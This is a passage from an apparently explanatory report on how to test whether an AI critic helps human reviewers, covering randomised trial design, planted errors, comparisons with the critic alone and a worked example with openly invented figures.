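Another option is to pool separate judgments by a fixed rule. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone because the two made different mistakes, and groups with several of each did best. But a pooled verdict doesn't show what is wrong with an output. A programmer who learns only that four out of six judges rejected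 the `/safedir` program still has to find the fault.

### A fair comparison

To find out whether the critic helps, a team should have a computer randomly choose which outputs come with a critique. If reviewers choose, they may ask for help with the hardest outputs, which would make the critic look worse than it is. Reviewers who see some critiques may also learn to look for the same faults in outputs without them, so a large team might do better to have each reviewer work either with or without critiques for the whole trial.

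The critic should run on every output in the trial, but only one of the two groups of reviewers should see its critiques. The team can then compare both groups on the outputs where the critic was wrong. Results should be reported separately for correct objections, false objections, missed errors and outputs where the critic correctly raised no objection.

Comparing reviewers' judgments before and after they read a critique can't replace this design. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. But no experts rescored the videos without the AI, so the improvement could have come partly from taking a second look.

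EduPanel also shows why the answer key should be independent of the AI. One researcher decided the correct scores after reading both the experts' comments and the AI's. When the researchers instead measured errors against summaries of the experts' first scores, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10.

A trial should record time and confidence as well as accuracy. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the answer made people spend far longer on the advice, and in the bean task they spent nearly twice as long relative to their first attempt. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they were wrong about whether to follow the advice than when they were right, so a manager who judged the process by reviewers' confidence would have been misled.

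Reviewers' results can also change with practice, but most experiments allow little of it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants the correct answers. When people got both the AI's explanations and the correct answers, they tended to do better with the AI than either the person or the AI did alone, but when they got explanations without the correct answers, they did worse than the better of the two alone.

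That comparison includes few studies with feedback, and none randomly assigned who got it. But its result agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that students learned to distrust a bad chatbot only when someone showed them the correct answers. Practice can also reduce the benefit of help, as it did in the fact-checking experiment. A team should therefore repeat its trial after a few months, and give reviewers feedback during the trial only if they will also get it in their normal work.

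### What to compare the reviewer with

Reviewers may do better with a critic than without it, yet still do worse than the critic alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers do when they accept or reject an output. The 2026 update, which drew on almost entirely different studies, found a similar gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35.

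For a critic, "AI alone" means rejecting every output the critic objects to and accepting the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may have to stay involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons even where the AI alone is more accurate. A team should still measure how much less accurate reviewers using the critic are than the critic alone, because the gap shows how much accuracy the team loses by leaving the decision to people, or how badly reviewers are using the critic.

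Reviewers can do better with a model's answers than either they or the model would alone, even without evaluating any arguments. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, so they are right 65% of the time. A model is right 75% of the time, including on the questions the person can't answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, they will be right 82.5% of the time.

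This strategy may explain part of a well-known success. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a language model answered questions more accurately than either the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to see whether questioning the model had helped. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent more messages when their final answer was wrong (5.6 on average) than when it was right (4.5). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6.

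Longer conversations with the model went with more mistakes, whereas we would expect better answers if people had succeeded by cross-examining it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people instead answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The advantage of combining people's knowledge with the model's in this way would shrink as models learn the facts that people know. This evidence is indirect, because hard questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. On a reading comprehension test, however, conversation length made no difference, so deference alone probably doesn't explain the result.

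A team can test whether the critic's arguments add anything to its verdicts by having reviewers record their own verdict and confidence before they see the critique. The team can then calculate how accurate reviewers would have been if they had kept their own verdict whenever they were confident and otherwise taken the critic's. If reviewers who read the full critiques are no more accurate than this rule, the arguments are adding nothing.

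### Planting errors

Once a review process is in use, nobody knows the correct decision for most outputs. A team can still check its reviewers by planting known errors in the critic's real critiques. It could add a false objection to a critique of a sound program, or remove a true objection from a critique of a flawed one. Removing an objection tests whether reviewers notice a problem the critic missed, since they would rarely learn about such misses in normal work.

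EduPanel used planted errors to test whether experts could tell when an AI grader was wrong. The AI scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and the researchers changed some of its scores by at least two points. The main analysis compared 26 false scores with 80 scores that the AI had got roughly right. In the instructions, the researchers warned experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention that they had altered its scores. The experts rated how much they agreed with each score, and a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as catching an error.

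| | Share that experts disagreed with |
|---|---|
| False scores that were too high (9) | 51% |
| False scores that were too low (17) | 40% |
| All false scores (26) | 44% |
| Scores the AI had got roughly right (80) | 10% |

The experts missed more than half of the planted errors, catching 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They weren't accepting everything, though, since they gave a randomly chosen false score a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct one about 77% of the time.

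A reviewer can notice an error without acting on it. After seeing the AI's scores, experts revised their own for 21% of the false scores and 17% of the correct ones. They had already scored the videos alone, so they could reject a false score by leaving their own unchanged, and a low revision rate isn't a failure in those cases. But they also made little use of the AI's correct scores. A team could treat a reviewer's disagreement with the AI as a reason for a second check, even if the reviewer changes nothing.

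The experts made 312 judgments of false scores, but on only 26 errors in 12 videos. Adding experts would show more clearly how people differ, but not whether other errors are easier or harder to catch. For a catch rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points with 26 independent errors and about ten with 100. The gap between the 51% and 40% catch rates comes from nine errors of one kind and 17 of the other, so it may reflect which scores the researchers happened to change.

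The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than real ones. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that a person could verify from the video without specialist knowledge. One video contained a real mistake about when a dividing cell copies its DNA. The AI detected it, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone. Planted errors of the kind used in EduPanel can't show how reviewers handle faults they lack the knowledge to recognise.

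About a quarter of the scores in this test's main analysis were wrong, and about 59% of the experts' disagreements were justified. If only one score in 20 had been wrong and the experts had behaved the same way, about 19% of their disagreements would have been justified. Teams should plant errors rarely enough that reviewers don't become more suspicious than usual, and make sure that no planted output goes into use.

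### A complete trial with invented numbers

In a hypothetical test, a company randomly assigns 2,000 programs to two groups of 1,000. Reviewers check the first group alone and the second with a critic. The critic also runs on the first group, but the reviewers don't see its output. Experts who never see the critiques later determine which programs were flawed. For simplicity, both groups contain 200 flawed programs and the critic makes the same number of mistakes in each.

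| | Programs in each group | Correct decisions alone | Correct decisions with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and the critic names the fault | 120 | 90 | 108 |
| Flawed, and the critic misses the fault | 80 | 48 | 20 |
| Sound, and the critic does not object | 760 | 646 | 722 |
| Sound, and the critic raises a false objection | 40 | 32 | 22 |
| All programs | 1,000 | 816 | 872 |

With the critic, reviewers' accuracy rises from 81.6% to 87.2%, but they do worse on the 120 programs where the critic is wrong. They make the right decision on 80 of these (67%) without the critic and on only 42 (35%) with it. The critic alone would have been right 88.0% of the time, slightly more often than the reviewers who used it.

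Whether the company should use the critic depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the next table, rejecting a sound program counts as one unit of harm, and accepting a flawed one counts as one, four or ten units.

| Policy | Flawed programs accepted | Sound programs rejected | Total harm at 1 unit | At 4 units | At 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review without the critic | 62 | 122 | 184 | 370 | 742 |
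| Review with the critic | 72 | 56 | 128 | 344 | 776 |
| Obey the critic | 80 | 40 | 120 | 360 | 840 |

With the critic, reviewers reject 66 fewer sound programs but accept 10 more flawed ones. If accepting a flawed program is less than twice as bad as rejecting a sound one, the company does best to rely on the critic alone. If it is 2 to 6.6 times as bad, the company does best to have people review with the critic, and if it is more than 6.6 times as bad, without it. A game company and a medical device company could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same trial.

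The company should also count the reviewers' time. If reading the critique adds two minutes per program, 1,000 programs take another 33 hours.

The drop in corrections from 80 to 42 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the rise in accepted flawed programs from 62 to 72 could easily be, so the threshold of 6.6 is very uncertain. A company whose decision depends on that threshold needs a trial with more flawed programs, which it could create by planting faults.

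The trial also lets the company estimate how well a second reviewer might do. The unaided reviewers and the hidden critic disagreed about 224 programs, of which 78 were flawed. Disputed programs are probably harder than average, so suppose a second person settles these disagreements and is right 70% of the time. The company would then accept about 55 flawed programs and reject about 52 sound ones. The total harm would be 107, 272 or 602 units, lower than for any policy in the table, but this would require 224 extra reviews. The 70% is a guess, so the company would have to test this arrangement in a new trial before adopting it.
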